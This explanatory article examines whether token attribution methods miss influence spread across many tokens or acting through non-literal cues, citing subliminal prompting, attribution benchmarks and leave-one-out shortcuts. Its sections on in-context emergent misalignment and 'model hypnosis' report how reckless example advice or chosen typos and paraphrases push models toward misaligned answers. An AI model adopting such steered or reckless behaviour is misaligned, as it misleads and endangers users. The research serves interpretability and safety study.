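# Do token attribution methods fail when influence is distributed and non-literal?

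## What is token attribution, and when is influence distributed or non-literal?

Token attribution methods estimate how much each token (a word or part of a word) in a language model's input contributed to its output. They usually give each token a score, and software often displays the scores as highlighting, with the strongest colour on the highest scores. Researchers and engineers use the scores to debug wrong answers or to check whether a model relied on something it should have ignored, such as a person's gender. These methods are part of a wider field, feature attribution, which also scores the pixels of an image or the columns of a table.

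### From tokens to one number

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words mostly get one token each, but words in other languages need more. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the input "so long and thanks for". To produce longer text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

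Inside the model, each token first becomes a list of numbers, its embedding. The layers of the network combine the embeddings into one list of numbers at the last position, the hidden state y. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, write the next step as z = Wy, where W is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token and z holds one raw score, or logit, for each. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

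p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

An attribution method explains a single number, such as the probability p of "all", its logit, or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is a common choice for classification models. An attribution score is the number the method assigns to an input token, or group of tokens, for its contribution to that output.

### The value function

Most methods estimate a token's contribution from what the model would have produced with less input. Let N be the set of all tokens in the prompt and S any subset of them. The value function v(S) is the model's output score when only the tokens in S are kept, so v(N) is the score for the full prompt and v(∅) is the score with every token removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods fit one scheme with three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to measure,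 and how to summarize the resulting function for a human reader. A prompt of 101 tokens has 2^101 subsets, about 2.5 × 10^30, each with its own value of v, but an attribution method typically reduces these to 101 numbers.

"Gone" needs a definition, because most models have no standard way of handling a missing word. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list three options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*: use a fixed substitute, average over substitutes from a reference distribution, or average over substitutes that fit the features still present. For text, the fixed substitute may be a zero vector in place of the token's embedding, or a word outside the vocabulary. One can also delete the token, which shifts every later token one position earlier.

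Measured influence depends on whether a factor is replaced or blanked out. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked models for a decision and the three factors that influenced it most, then altered one factor at a time. In a comparison on two Claude models, swapping the top-ranked factor for a very different valid value changed the decision about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 53 percent for blanking it out. The three factors kept the same order either way, so the choice may matter less when only the ranking is needed.

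The choice of output matters at least as much. Suppose that 101 tokens each add 0.2 to the log-odds of some answer, which start at −10.1. Removing any one token always lowers the log-odds by 0.2. The full prompt gives the answer a probability of 0.99996, and removing one token lowers that by only about 0.00001. Nearly all the change in probability happens near the middle of the range, where going from 50 tokens to 51 raises it from 0.475 to 0.525. Both scales are valid, but someone looking at the full prompt would conclude from the probabilities that no token matters and from the log-odds that they all do.

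Four ways of measuring contribution recur in the literature. Ablation removes, masks or replaces part of the input and records how the output changes; *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the example of deleting "Hint: B" from a question to see whether the answer changes. A token's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added one by one. Interaction indices measure the joint effect of a set of tokens beyond their separate effects. Gradients measure how fast the output changes in response to a very small change in a token's embedding.

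### Distributed influence and non-literal influence

Token attribution is most convincing when one token clearly drives a prediction. Liu and colleagues used a gradient method to trace a small Llama model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the token "Columbia" earlier in the text. Such a score is easy to interpret because the effect is concentrated in one token and a person can guess the connection. In other cases, the effect may be spread across many tokens, or the connection may be hard to guess.

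Distributed influence is an effect that many tokens produce together, while each alone has little or no measurable effect. It can arise from redundancy, where several tokens can each play the same role, so removing one changes nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. A test that removes one rock at a time would find that neither made a difference, because the bottle still breaks each time.

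Distributed influence can also arise from synergy, where the combined effect of several tokens exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, use the example of the idiom "raining cats and dogs", which a model may interpret as heavy rain only when all four words are present. *InstaSHAP* (2025) treats redundancy and synergy as the two major types of interaction between features, and both can occur in the same prompt.

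How often strict redundancy occurs is less clear. Mueller, writing about components inside a network rather than input tokens, noted that no one had yet shown simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model. When several causes act in the same direction, their effects generally add up, so each can be measured. If this also holds for prompts, distributed influence will more often appear as many small effects than as many exact zeros. The log-odds example shows that the choice of scale can turn small effects into near-zeros.

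Non-literal influence comes from something other than the meaning of the tokens, such as their style, length or format, or a statistical link that the model learned between tokens with no evident connection. For example, Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, told Llama models that they loved a certain number and then asked for their favourite animal. Experiments of this kind pair particular numbers with particular animals, such as 747 with eagles and 087 with owls, although nothing in the meaning of 087 concerns owls. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that the most effective number made "owls" 156 times as probable as it was without any such instruction, and "eagles" about 500 times. For "dogs", even the best of the tested numbers left the probability at a tenth of its starting value. The comparison prompt lacks the whole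 instruction, so part of the change may come from "you love" and not from the number. A large multiple of a tiny probability can also still be tiny.

The two properties are independent. Whether influence is distributed depends on how many tokens share the effect, and whether it is literal depends on how they produce it. The number 087 is a single token in Llama's vocabulary, and it acts non-literally. A restaurant review with thirty separate complaints acts literally through many tokens, and any one complaint might be enough for a "negative" verdict. Influence is both distributed and non-literal when a prompt's formal tone leads to a formal reply but no single word sets that tone. The line between literal and non-literal influence is not always clear. "Columbia" is the name of a university and does not refer to politics, so whether it influences a model literally when it makes "liberal" more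 likely depends on how much of a word's reputation one counts as part of its content.

### Failing to locate and failing to explain

An attribution method can fail by giving low scores to the tokens that matter. It can also identify the right tokens without explaining how they influence the output. For example, a high score on 087 is correct, but it doesn't explain what 087 has to do with owls.

These are separate problems, because the value function records only which tokens are present and the resulting score, not what the tokens mean. Someone with all 2.5 × 10^30 values of v for a prompt would know the effect of every combination of tokens, and so where the influence lies, but still not the reason for it. The same values could belong to a prompt made of 101 complaints or to one whose 101 tokens merely share a quirk of capitalisation. Telling these apart requires another experiment, such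 as keeping the complaints and changing the capitals.

Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, say that attribution shows what the model used and not how the model processed it. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) makes a similar disclaimer. It is therefore fair to defend the methods on the grounds that they were never presented as explanations, but this defence is weaker when applied to how people use them. When the highest score falls on a meaningful word, people naturally assume that the word's meaning caused the output, and the score doesn't show whether something else did.

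Velmurugan separates four things that a "link" between a number and an animal might mean: the two vary together in the model's outputs, their vectors in the output vocabulary point in similar directions, the animal can be read from a hidden state, or that hidden state controls the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others, so explaining a link can require several kinds of evidence.

### Five rules over 101 tokens

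Nobody knows all of v for a real prompt, so it is hard to tell whether a method has missed something. Toy value functions avoid this problem. Each of the five below covers 101 tokens, with v(∅) = 0 and v(N) = 1, and |S| is the number of tokens present.

- Sum: v(S) = |S|/101. A text version is a prompt of 101 formal words, each of which raises a formality score for the reply by the same small amount.
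- Any: v(S) = 1 if at least one token is present, and 0 otherwise. Zheng and colleagues use "This movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough for a negative verdict. Stretch it to 101 such adjectives.
- Majority: v(S) = 1 if at least 51 tokens are present. Imagine a prompt of 101 French words, and a model that answers in French only while more than half of them remain.
- All: v(S) = 1 only if all 101 tokens are present. "Raining cats and dogs" is a four-word case; a long password is a purer one.
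- Parity: v(S) = 1 if the number of tokens present is odd. Ordinary prose offers hardly any examples. The nearest is a stack of negations ("it is false that it is false that..."), where each further one reverses the claim.

Any is pure redundancy and all is pure synergy. Majority has some of each, since 51 tokens must act together to produce the effect and the full prompt has 50 more than that. Sum has neither. Parity fits neither label well, because two tokens together cancel out but no token is ever redundant.

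The rules are test cases, not findings about real models. Dhamdhere and colleagues used majority and all (which they call "unanimity") in the same way, as functions simple enough to argue on paper about what a good method should return. The five rules are also not equally likely to appear in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) reports that transformers reliably learn majority at moderate lengths, whereas a transformer with random parameters almost surely fails at parity once the input is long enough. The proof covers only random parameters, so it does not rule out parity in a trained model, but it does suggest treating parity as a stress test rather than a guess about how models handle text.

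### Two senses of "individually irrelevant"

The definition of distributed influence refers to tokens that have little or no effect alone, but "alone" is ambiguous. It can mean removing a single token i from the full prompt, which gives v(N) − v(N∖{i}), or starting with no tokens and adding i, which gives v({i}) − v(∅). Covert and colleagues list these as distinct ways of scoring a feature, each essentially the reverse of the other. The five rules give the following results, which are the same for every token.

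| Rule | Remove one token from the full input | Add one token to an empty input |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1/101 | 1/101 |
| Any | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 0 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 |

When any one complaint is enough to produce the result, removing one from the full text changes nothing because a hundred others remain, but adding one to an empty text produces the result. A password works the opposite way because every character is required. Typing one character into an empty box does nothing, while removing one from the full string makes the password fail. Under either rule, a finding that a token "has no effect" therefore depends as much on whether the test started from the full or the empty input as on the token itself.

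The two starting points also rank factors differently in practice. Pawar and colleagues tested eight models or model settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on matching clients to financial advisors and rating the risk of prompts. They measured necessity, meaning how often changing one factor changed the decision, and sufficiency, meaning how often the decision stayed the same when they kept that factor and removed the other changeable ones. The rank correlation between necessity and sufficiency ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task and from 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk task. The comparison covers only the three factors that the models had named, and these were profile fields and passages, not tokens, but it shows that a factor's rank can depend heavily on which test is used.

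No token in the sum is strictly irrelevant, but each contributes only 1/101, or just under 0.01. Mueller points out that interpretability studies often keep only the components whose effect exceeds an arbitrary threshold. A threshold of 0.05 would exclude all 101 tokens, even though together they account for the entire effect.

Parity is the opposite extreme. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) uses a measure called sensitivity, which is the number of positions in a given input where flipping that position alone changes the output. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity at every input, so each of the 101 tokens always matters. Majority has zero sensitivity when all the tokens are present and when none are, but a token decides the outcome when exactly 50 of the other 100 are present. Neither single-token test covers that case.

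Only majority, then, makes every token irrelevant in both senses. Running both tests on all 101 tokens takes 204 values of v, including those of the full and the empty input. Under majority, these values are the same as they would be if the threshold were 2 or 100 instead of 51. They would also be the same if v were 1 whenever at least two of three particular tokens were present and the other 98 had no effect. So if both tests give zero for every token, we can't tell from the zeros whether three tokens have influence or all 101 do.

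## Do language models show this kind of influence in practice?

Researchers have measured non-literal influence and distributed influence in language models, though mostly in separate experiments. A single number in a prompt can shift a model's stated preferences for no evident reason, and a set of harmful examples can jointly change how a model answers unrelated questions. In an August 2026 experiment, the influence was both non-literal and distributed, as many typos or rewordings, each with a limited effect, together reversed a model's answer.

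### Numbers and favourite animals

The idea that numbers can carry a preference came from research on training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and threw out any list that broke a strict format. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a "student" model on the remaining lists. The student came to prefer owls, although the lists contained only numbers. The same happened with other animals and with computer code in place of numbers, but not reliably when the teacher and student had different base models.

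In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues looked for a similar link within a prompt, without any training. They told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, that it loved owls and asked for its favourite animal. "Owl" was the most probable next token, and they searched the rest of the distribution for the most probable numbers and found 087. They then told the model that it loved the number 087 and asked the same question. The probability of "owl" rose from 1 percent, enough to put it among the five most probable tokens. The number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1 percent to 90 percent. This method, called subliminal prompting, worked for 12 of 18 animals and failed for the others, including bulls, dogs and lions.

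Zur and colleagues explain this by token entanglement. The matrix W, which turns the hidden state y into logits, has tens of thousands of rows but only a few thousand entries in each, so the rows can't all be perpendicular to each other. A change in y that raises the logit of "owl" therefore also raises the logits of tokens whose rows point in a similar direction, and they suggest that 087 is one of these tokens.

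This accounts more easily for the first step of their method than for the second. When the prompt mentions owls, "owl" and 087 are both possible outputs, and any overlap between their rows acts directly. When the prompt mentions 087, the layers of the network have to turn that input into a hidden state that favours owls, and the rows of W don't explain how. A shortage of dimensions also doesn't force any particular pair of rows to overlap much. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in size, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction, so a strong overlap between "owl" and 087 would come from training. The selection step can also pick numbers with no special link to owls, because some numbers will always top the list after an owl prompt, even if the prompt made all numbers more likely by a similar amount.

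### Later tests of token entanglement

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* reports the effect for most of 56 animals in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For 52 of them, the most effective number made the animal more probable than an empty prompt did. A count based on absolute increases instead of ratios gives 41. The two counts are hard to reconcile, since for any one number the ratio is above one exactly when the increase is positive, but even the lower count covers nearly three quarters of the animals.

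The same experiments are evidence against a purely geometric explanation. The effect appeared for 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-tuned model but for only one of 20 in the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. The two models' output rows are nearly identical (correlation 0.979), so overlapping rows cannot be the whole cause. The base model may simply not treat "you love 087" as an instruction.

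In September 2026, Velmurugan compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on 18 animals and 1,110 numbers of up to three digits. If entanglement works in both directions, the numbers that become more probable after an owl prompt should also be the ones that make owls more probable. The correlation between the two effects, averaged over animals, was 0.109 in the smaller model and 0.085 in the larger one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Correlations this small account for only about 1 percent of the variation, so a pair as strong as 23 and "cat" is far from typical. The similarity of output rows predicted the effect less well in the larger model, where its correlation with behaviour was 0.108, compared with 0.188 in the smaller one.

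Velmurugan's tests on Qwen show how a scoring method can create a link. Llama has a single token for each of these numbers, whereas Qwen splits a number into several, so its score has to combine several probabilities. In two small Qwen3 models, Velmurugan added up the log-probabilities of all the digits for 1,000 three-digit strings, and the positive association did not reappear: the correlations were −0.050 and −0.048. Pooling one-, two- and three-digit strings and averaging each score per token gave +0.097 and +0.233 instead. The law of total covariance explains the reversal. Let X be the score of a number after an animal prompt, Y the score of the animal after a number prompt, and w the number of digits:

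Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | w)] + Cov(E[X | w], E[Y | w])

The first term is the average association among numbers of the same length. The second is the association between the averages of the three length groups. Averaging per token shifts the group averages of X, and here it made the second term large enough to outweigh the first. When Velmurugan standardized the scores within each length, the correlations returned to −0.049 and −0.032. The apparent link between numbers and animals came from differences between short and long numbers.

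This doesn't refute the jump from 1 to 90 percent for "cat", because one pair can be strong while the correlation over 1,000 numbers is near zero. But it does complicate the idea of an entangled token. If Qwen-2.5 splits numbers as the Qwen3 models do, it receives 23 as two tokens. *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, reports that a number in ordinary digits raised the probability of an animal from 1 percent to 93 percent. The same number still gave 75 percent in Roman numerals, 71 percent in Chinese and 34 percent in Thai. These forms use different tokens, so part of the effect seems to come from the number as a concept rather than from one entry in the vocabulary. The researchers write in their heading that the effect "sometimes" survives translation, so it may not do so for every pair.

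Subliminal prompting is therefore a well-supported case of non-literal influence, whatever its mechanism, but the influence isn't distributed. It depends on one number, which is at most a few tokens long even in Qwen, and replacing that number with another would reveal the influence.

### Influence from training data is a different question

In subliminal learning, a student model is influenced by thousands of number lists, but token attribution cannot measure that influence because the lists act by changing the model's weights. They are not in the prompt when someone later asks the student for its favourite animal. The same lists may not work as a prompt either. Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the hidden traits with in-context learning, where a model reads the data in its prompt, but this did not detect them reliably.

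The two effects may also have different causes. Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement as an explanation of both, partly because subliminal prompting and subliminal learning succeeded and failed in overlapping cases. According to *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), subliminal learning can occur without entanglement across the vocabulary and depends instead on rare "divergence tokens", the points in the data where teachers with different preferences would have predicted different tokens.

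The effect of fine-tuning can depend on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Before fine-tuning, the model named wolves 8.9 percent of the time. In the setting with the strongest effect for Qwen's standard system prompt, the fine-tuned model named them 50.4 percent of the time when tested with that same prompt, 19.9 percent with a ChatGPT prompt instead, and 12.9 percent with no system prompt.

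For cats and eagles, switching on the added weights only at the tokens of the name "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, and switching them on at every other token instead removed most of it. More generally, Nief and colleagues traced the effect to tokens that appear in both training and testing, including the chat template's standard markers, which separate the user's turns from the model's. After this kind of training, a name or formatting marker in the prompt can therefore influence the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The influence of "Qwen" is again concentrated, and swapping the system prompt is enough to reveal it.

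### Misalignment from examples in the prompt

Emergent misalignment is a failure in which a model that picks up bad behaviour in one narrow area starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. Researchers first observed it after fine-tuning, but examples in a prompt can also cause it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful text alone is enough to cause it. They placed eight pieces of reckless advice on finance or extreme sports before questions on other subjects. One version presented the advice as responses to a series of prompts and left the final response for the model to fill in. The other presented the same advice, word for word, as document excerpts to consult.

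With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of misaligned answers was higher with the first version than with the second, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. With the document version, less than 1 percent of answers were misaligned. The gap appeared in all ten sets of advice for each topic, and on the 35 of 64 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk, medicine, illegality or acute vulnerability. A second model judged the answers, and human raters who didn't know which version they were reading confirmed the difference.

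To find out what the first version added, Liu, Wang and colleagues went back to documents. They tested harmful and safe documents of matched length, each with and without a request to continue the style and attitude of the text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for finance and sports.

| | No request to continue | Request to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 0.0 and 1.4 | 54.3 and 54.3 |
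| Safe documents | 0.0 and 0.0 | 0.0 and 0.0 |

This is almost exactly the all rule with two members. Neither the harmful content nor the request has much effect alone, and removing either one from the full prompt removes the effect. The result is evidence of synergy between two parts of a prompt in a large model, but it doesn't show synergy among a hundred tokens.

The examples themselves are redundant. In Gemini, the finance gap was strongest with two to eight examples and weaker in longer contexts, where the model refused more often. If two examples can produce the effect, deleting one of eight should leave it largely intact, and each example would get a leave-one-out score near zero. This is an inference from how the gap varied with the number of examples, since the main comparison changed the presentation of all eight at once. The influence is even more diffuse across tokens, because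 each piece of advice contains many words, few of which are likely to be essential.

It is less clear that the influence is non-literal. Safe documents had no effect, so what the examples recommend matters. The step from bad financial advice to bad advice about loneliness goes beyond their literal content, but the connection is easy to guess, since the model adopts the reckless attitude the examples display. The influence of the framing is mostly literal too. Question-and-answer formatting had no effect when labels described the pairs as negative examples or as other people's cases, but a plain request to continue raised the rate for finance documents from 0 to 68 percent with the same harmful answers.

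The strongest sign of a format effect comes from conversation history. Liu, Wang and colleagues placed the harmful answers either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, then asked the model to continue in the same manner. When the answers were in the assistant's turns, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2 percent of the time for finance and 19.0 percent for sports, but when they were in tool output, the rate was less than 2 percent. Gemini's rates were almost the same in both cases. Without the request to continue, neither history took the rate above 4.8 percent in either model. A few role markers can therefore determine whether a long stretch of text has any influence, but only in some models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between demonstrations and documents.

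### Typos, paraphrases and other weak cues

Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, tested whether many irrelevant details could together influence a model's answer. They built prompts from slots with interchangeable contents. In one type of prompt, a story about a walk in the woods has 20 sentences, each with ten possible paraphrases. Another type keeps the story fixed and varies the typos, including missing capitals and full stops. The remaining types vary the animals in a list of ten or the values in a block of technical metadata, such as a time stamp or a server region. Every prompt ends with an unrelated question: whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, or whether the model is conscious.

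For each of 16 models and each pairing of cue and question, they ran 12,000 random prompts and fitted an additive formula to the log-odds of one answer:

log-odds ≈ β + β_1(s_1) + β_2(s_2) + ... + β_L(s_L)

Here β_i(s_i) is the estimated effect of putting fragment s_i in slot i. The formula explained a median of about 75 percent of the variance on prompts not used to fit it. The researchers then used it to search for prompts in which all the fragments favoured the same answer, and tested the hundred most promising in each direction.

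In a shorter, six-sentence version of the story, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" to the question about harm with a probability of 6 percent. One set of paraphrases raised this to 99.93 percent, and another lowered it to 0.000024 percent. The increase from 6 to 99.93 percent is about 10 units of log-odds, or 1.7 per sentence if all six contribute equally. Paraphrasing one sentence of the original story would then raise the probability from 6 to about 25 percent. But once all six sentences have been paraphrased, undoing one paraphrase would lower it only from 99.93 to about 99.6 percent. A test that undoes one paraphrase at a time and measures the change in probability would therefore make every sentence seem irrelevant, as in the earlier log-odds example with 101 tokens.

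To check that a single strong cue was not responsible, Boix-Adsera and Tessler computed an effective number of slots. If g_i is the contribution of slot i to the predicted gap between the two extreme prompts, then

L_eff = (Σ g_i)² / Σ g_i²

This equals L when all L slots contribute equally and 1 when a single slot does everything. Their examples include the following.

| Cue | Model and answer | Probability in the two extreme prompts | Effective slots |
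|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Qwen2.5-32B, "yes" to causing harm | 0.00 and 1.00 | 9.3 of 10 |
| Paraphrases | Gemma-2-9B, "yes" to being conscious | 0.00 and 1.00 | 17.6 of 20 |
| Typos | Qwen3-8B, "yes" to causing harm | 0.00 and 0.97 | 16.9 of 20 |
| Metadata | Qwen3-14B, prefers 5 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 4.0 of 12 |

The influence is strongly distributed in the first three examples. In the metadata example, one field, the request's priority, accounts for a large share of the effect.

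Boix-Adsera and Tessler also measured a dose-response curve by moving gradually from random prompts towards the extremes. They gave each fragment a selection weight proportional to exp(τβ_i), where a larger τ favours one answer more strongly. The measured log-odds often followed the formula's predictions far beyond the range of the random prompts, so in many cases small effects kept adding up even in combinations unlike any used in the fit.

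For short lists, they measured every combination. Ten slots with two possible animals each give 1,024 prompts, and they ran all of them for each of 16 draws of animals. This is a rare case in which the whole value function of a real model is known, although animals were swapped rather than removed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separate effects of the ten slots accounted for 87.3 percent of the variance in log-odds, and adding interactions between pairs raised this to 96.8 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, separate effects and pairs together accounted for 95.2 percent.

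Over ten slots, separate effects account for all of the variance under sum, 64 percent under majority (at least six of ten), about 1 percent each under any and all, and none under parity. At 87.3 percent, the animal lists fall between sum and majority. Interactions among seven or more slots contributed about 0.04 percent of the variance in Qwen, whereas under parity they would account for all of it. These figures cover one question and two small models on the log-odds scale, but they suggest that distributed influence can be much simpler than in the worst cases.

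Some cues influence the model less literally than others. Typos come closest to being purely non-literal, since a reader recovers the same story from either version. Paraphrases preserve the meaning of each sentence but change its style. For example, the story that led Gemma-2-9B to call itself conscious contains a "diminutive waterway" and a "mild zephyr". Animal names are irrelevant to the questions but still have associations. The list that led Qwen2.5-32B to approve of causing harm includes wasp, viper, vulture and hornet, while the opposite list includes penguin, guinea pig and red panda, so a person could guess at the connection. Animal lists made for one model also tended to work on others, as did some paraphrases and metadata, which would make sense if the models share associations.

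The effect also appears in commercial models, including one that reasons before answering. That model, Claude Sonnet 5, called itself conscious in anywhere from none to all of 100 samples per prompt, depending on the list of animals. GPT-5.6-terra answered "yes" to the question about harm between 31 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the typos. For these models, Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose combinations in which the answer was not already close to certain, so the results show that such large changes are possible, but not how often they happen.

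Ordinary prompts should show much weaker effects, because their cues mostly cancel. If each of L slots independently adds or subtracts the same amount c, the total effect has a standard deviation of c√L across random prompts. The two extremes are 2cL apart, which is 2√L times the standard deviation, or about 9 times for 20 slots. Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured a factor of about 10 on average for the non-reasoning models. A person who writes a prompt without searching for aligned cues will rarely get near either extreme, though a consistent style could align some cues by accident.

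Of the cases described here, only model hypnosis is well documented as both distributed and non-literal, most clearly when the cues are typos or paraphrases.

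## Can removing tokens reveal influence that no single token carries?

Removing one token at a time can't reveal redundant influence, because the remaining tokens make up for each loss. Removing random sets of tokens can reveal some of it if there are enough sets and the analysis allows for many small effects. Methods designed for long prompts usually save time by using few sets and assuming that only a few parts of the prompt matter, which is false when influence is distributed.

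### Leave-one-out scores

The leave-one-out score of token i is the change in output when that token alone is missing from the full prompt:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

When the output is text, v is usually the log-probability of the whole response. The score then measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same response without token i. The unit removed can also be a sentence or a paragraph. The method takes one run of the model for the full prompt and one more for each unit.

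The two rules with redundancy, "any" and "majority", are the only ones of the five that give every token a score of zero. Synergy doesn't cause this problem, because under the "all" rule every token is essential and scores 1. But those scores add up to 101, while the output changes by only 1 in total, so they can't be shares of the effect.

Removing two tokens at a time doesn't help. All 5,050 pairs score zero under both *any* and *majority*. The output changes only once 51 tokens are removed under *majority*, and only once all 101 are removed under *any*. Testing larger sets soon becomes impractical, since there are 79 million sets of five.

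### Repeated facts in long documents

Real documents often contain this kind of redundancy. A company report may show a figure in a chart, restate it in the text and repeat it in the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places* (October 2026), Yuan, Yao and colleagues examined questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark about long PDF files that marks where each answer comes from. For 19.5 percent of the questions in their main sample, a required fact also appeared outside the marked location. In a larger pool, this was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports. A language model annotated the questions, and two human reviewers who checked part of its work found copies it had missed, so the true overall rate may be closer to a third.

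The researchers then tested the effect of covering one copy of a fact. They chose 59 facts with copies and 98 controls whose key figure or phrase appeared only in the marked location. Each model received six pages, including a copy if there was one. The researchers covered either the marked location or every annotated instance of the fact. The table shows the results for facts with copies, as percentages of the answers that were correct when nothing was covered.

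| Model | Still correct with one location covered | Still correct with every instance covered | Correct in the first case, wrong in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 | 55.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |

For 41 to 56 percent of these answers, a test that covers a single location would miss that the answer depends on the fact. For the controls, only 11 to 33 percent of answers survived the same test. Each percentage in the table is based on only 25 to 32 answers. The researchers chose facts that had copies, so the figures describe what happens when a copy is present, not how often the problem arises. Even covering every instance of the fact doesn't reveal which copy the model used.

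The same weakness can affect benchmarks for attribution. DocAttriBench, for example, masks one element of a page at a time to find which one supports an answer. It selects the element whose loss makes the answer least predictable, then discards ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues found that it retained 68 percent of the questions without a copy (78 of 115) but only 37 percent of those with one (11 of 30). The gap appeared for every type of evidence, but they had no access to the filtering records and could not show that the copies caused it. A benchmark that drops questions with copies will make leave-one-out look more reliable than it is.

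A partial remedy is to find the copies first and mask them together. To automate this, a model reads the marked region, writes down the fact it contains, and checks other regions for the same fact. In three models, this reduced the share of answers that survived masking from 76–86 percent to 32–38 percent, which is 78 percent of the reduction from masking every annotated copy. The method works because copies of a fact resemble each other, so it has no shared fact to search for when the influence comes from, for example, twenty typos that push a model towards the same answer.

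Another response to redundancy is to discount it. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a score called RISE, which is meant to stay the same when someone repeats an instruction five times. RISE is based on conditional mutual information, I(C_i; T | the other units), the information that a unit of context C_i provides about the next token T beyond what the rest of the context provides. It then divides each unit's value by the total over all units.

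If a prompt contains two exact copies of a unit, neither adds anything to the other, and the researchers prove that both score zero. This fits poorly with their own example, in which two people give the same directions to a café and the explanation is supposed to credit the first. It also conflicts with their result that adding redundant text leaves the original scores unchanged, because copying a unit would reduce its score to zero. In their test of GPT-2 with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results on both measures, including the standard deviations. RISE may help identify units that a prompt could do without, but deleting every unit that scores zero would remove both copies.

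### Faster versions of leave-one-out

Running a large model once for every sentence of a long prompt is expensive. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts to make it more than 300 times faster:

- They store the model's intermediate results for the text before each deletion, which removing a later sentence doesn't change. This saves about half of the computation.
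- They score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the paragraphs that matter most.
- They use a smaller model from the same family. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88.

The main test of AttriBoT was whether it recovered the sentences with unusually high leave-one-out scores in the large model. A method could pass this test perfectly and still give every token a score of zero under "any" and "majority". Scoring paragraphs first helps a little. If ten sentences in a paragraph repeat the same fact, removing the paragraph has a large effect, but removing the sentences one by one in the next step still has none. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the sums of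 their sentence scores. This suggests that redundancy within paragraphs was rare in that dataset, but the comparison can't detect facts repeated across different paragraphs.

Using a smaller model may be riskier when influence is non-literal. Two models of different sizes will often agree on which sentence contains an answer, but one may link a number to an animal when the other doesn't. Even the base and instruction-tuned versions of one Llama model differed greatly in how often they showed such a link.

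*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) describes a newer algorithm that avoids testing each token separately. It gives each token a weight from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully removed) by gradually masking the model's attention to that token. The algorithm then expands the output as a Taylor series around the full prompt. An ordinary gradient supplies the first-order terms. For the higher-order terms, the algorithm differentiates the gradient along random directions, and each such "sketch" gives a rough estimate for all tokens at once. It then computes exact scores for the tokens with the largest expected errors.

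The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, which requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. If it holds, the number of model evaluations needed to estimate all n leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε is of the order of

min{n, √(log(1/ε)) / ε}

For a fixed ε, this number stops growing once the prompt is long enough. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

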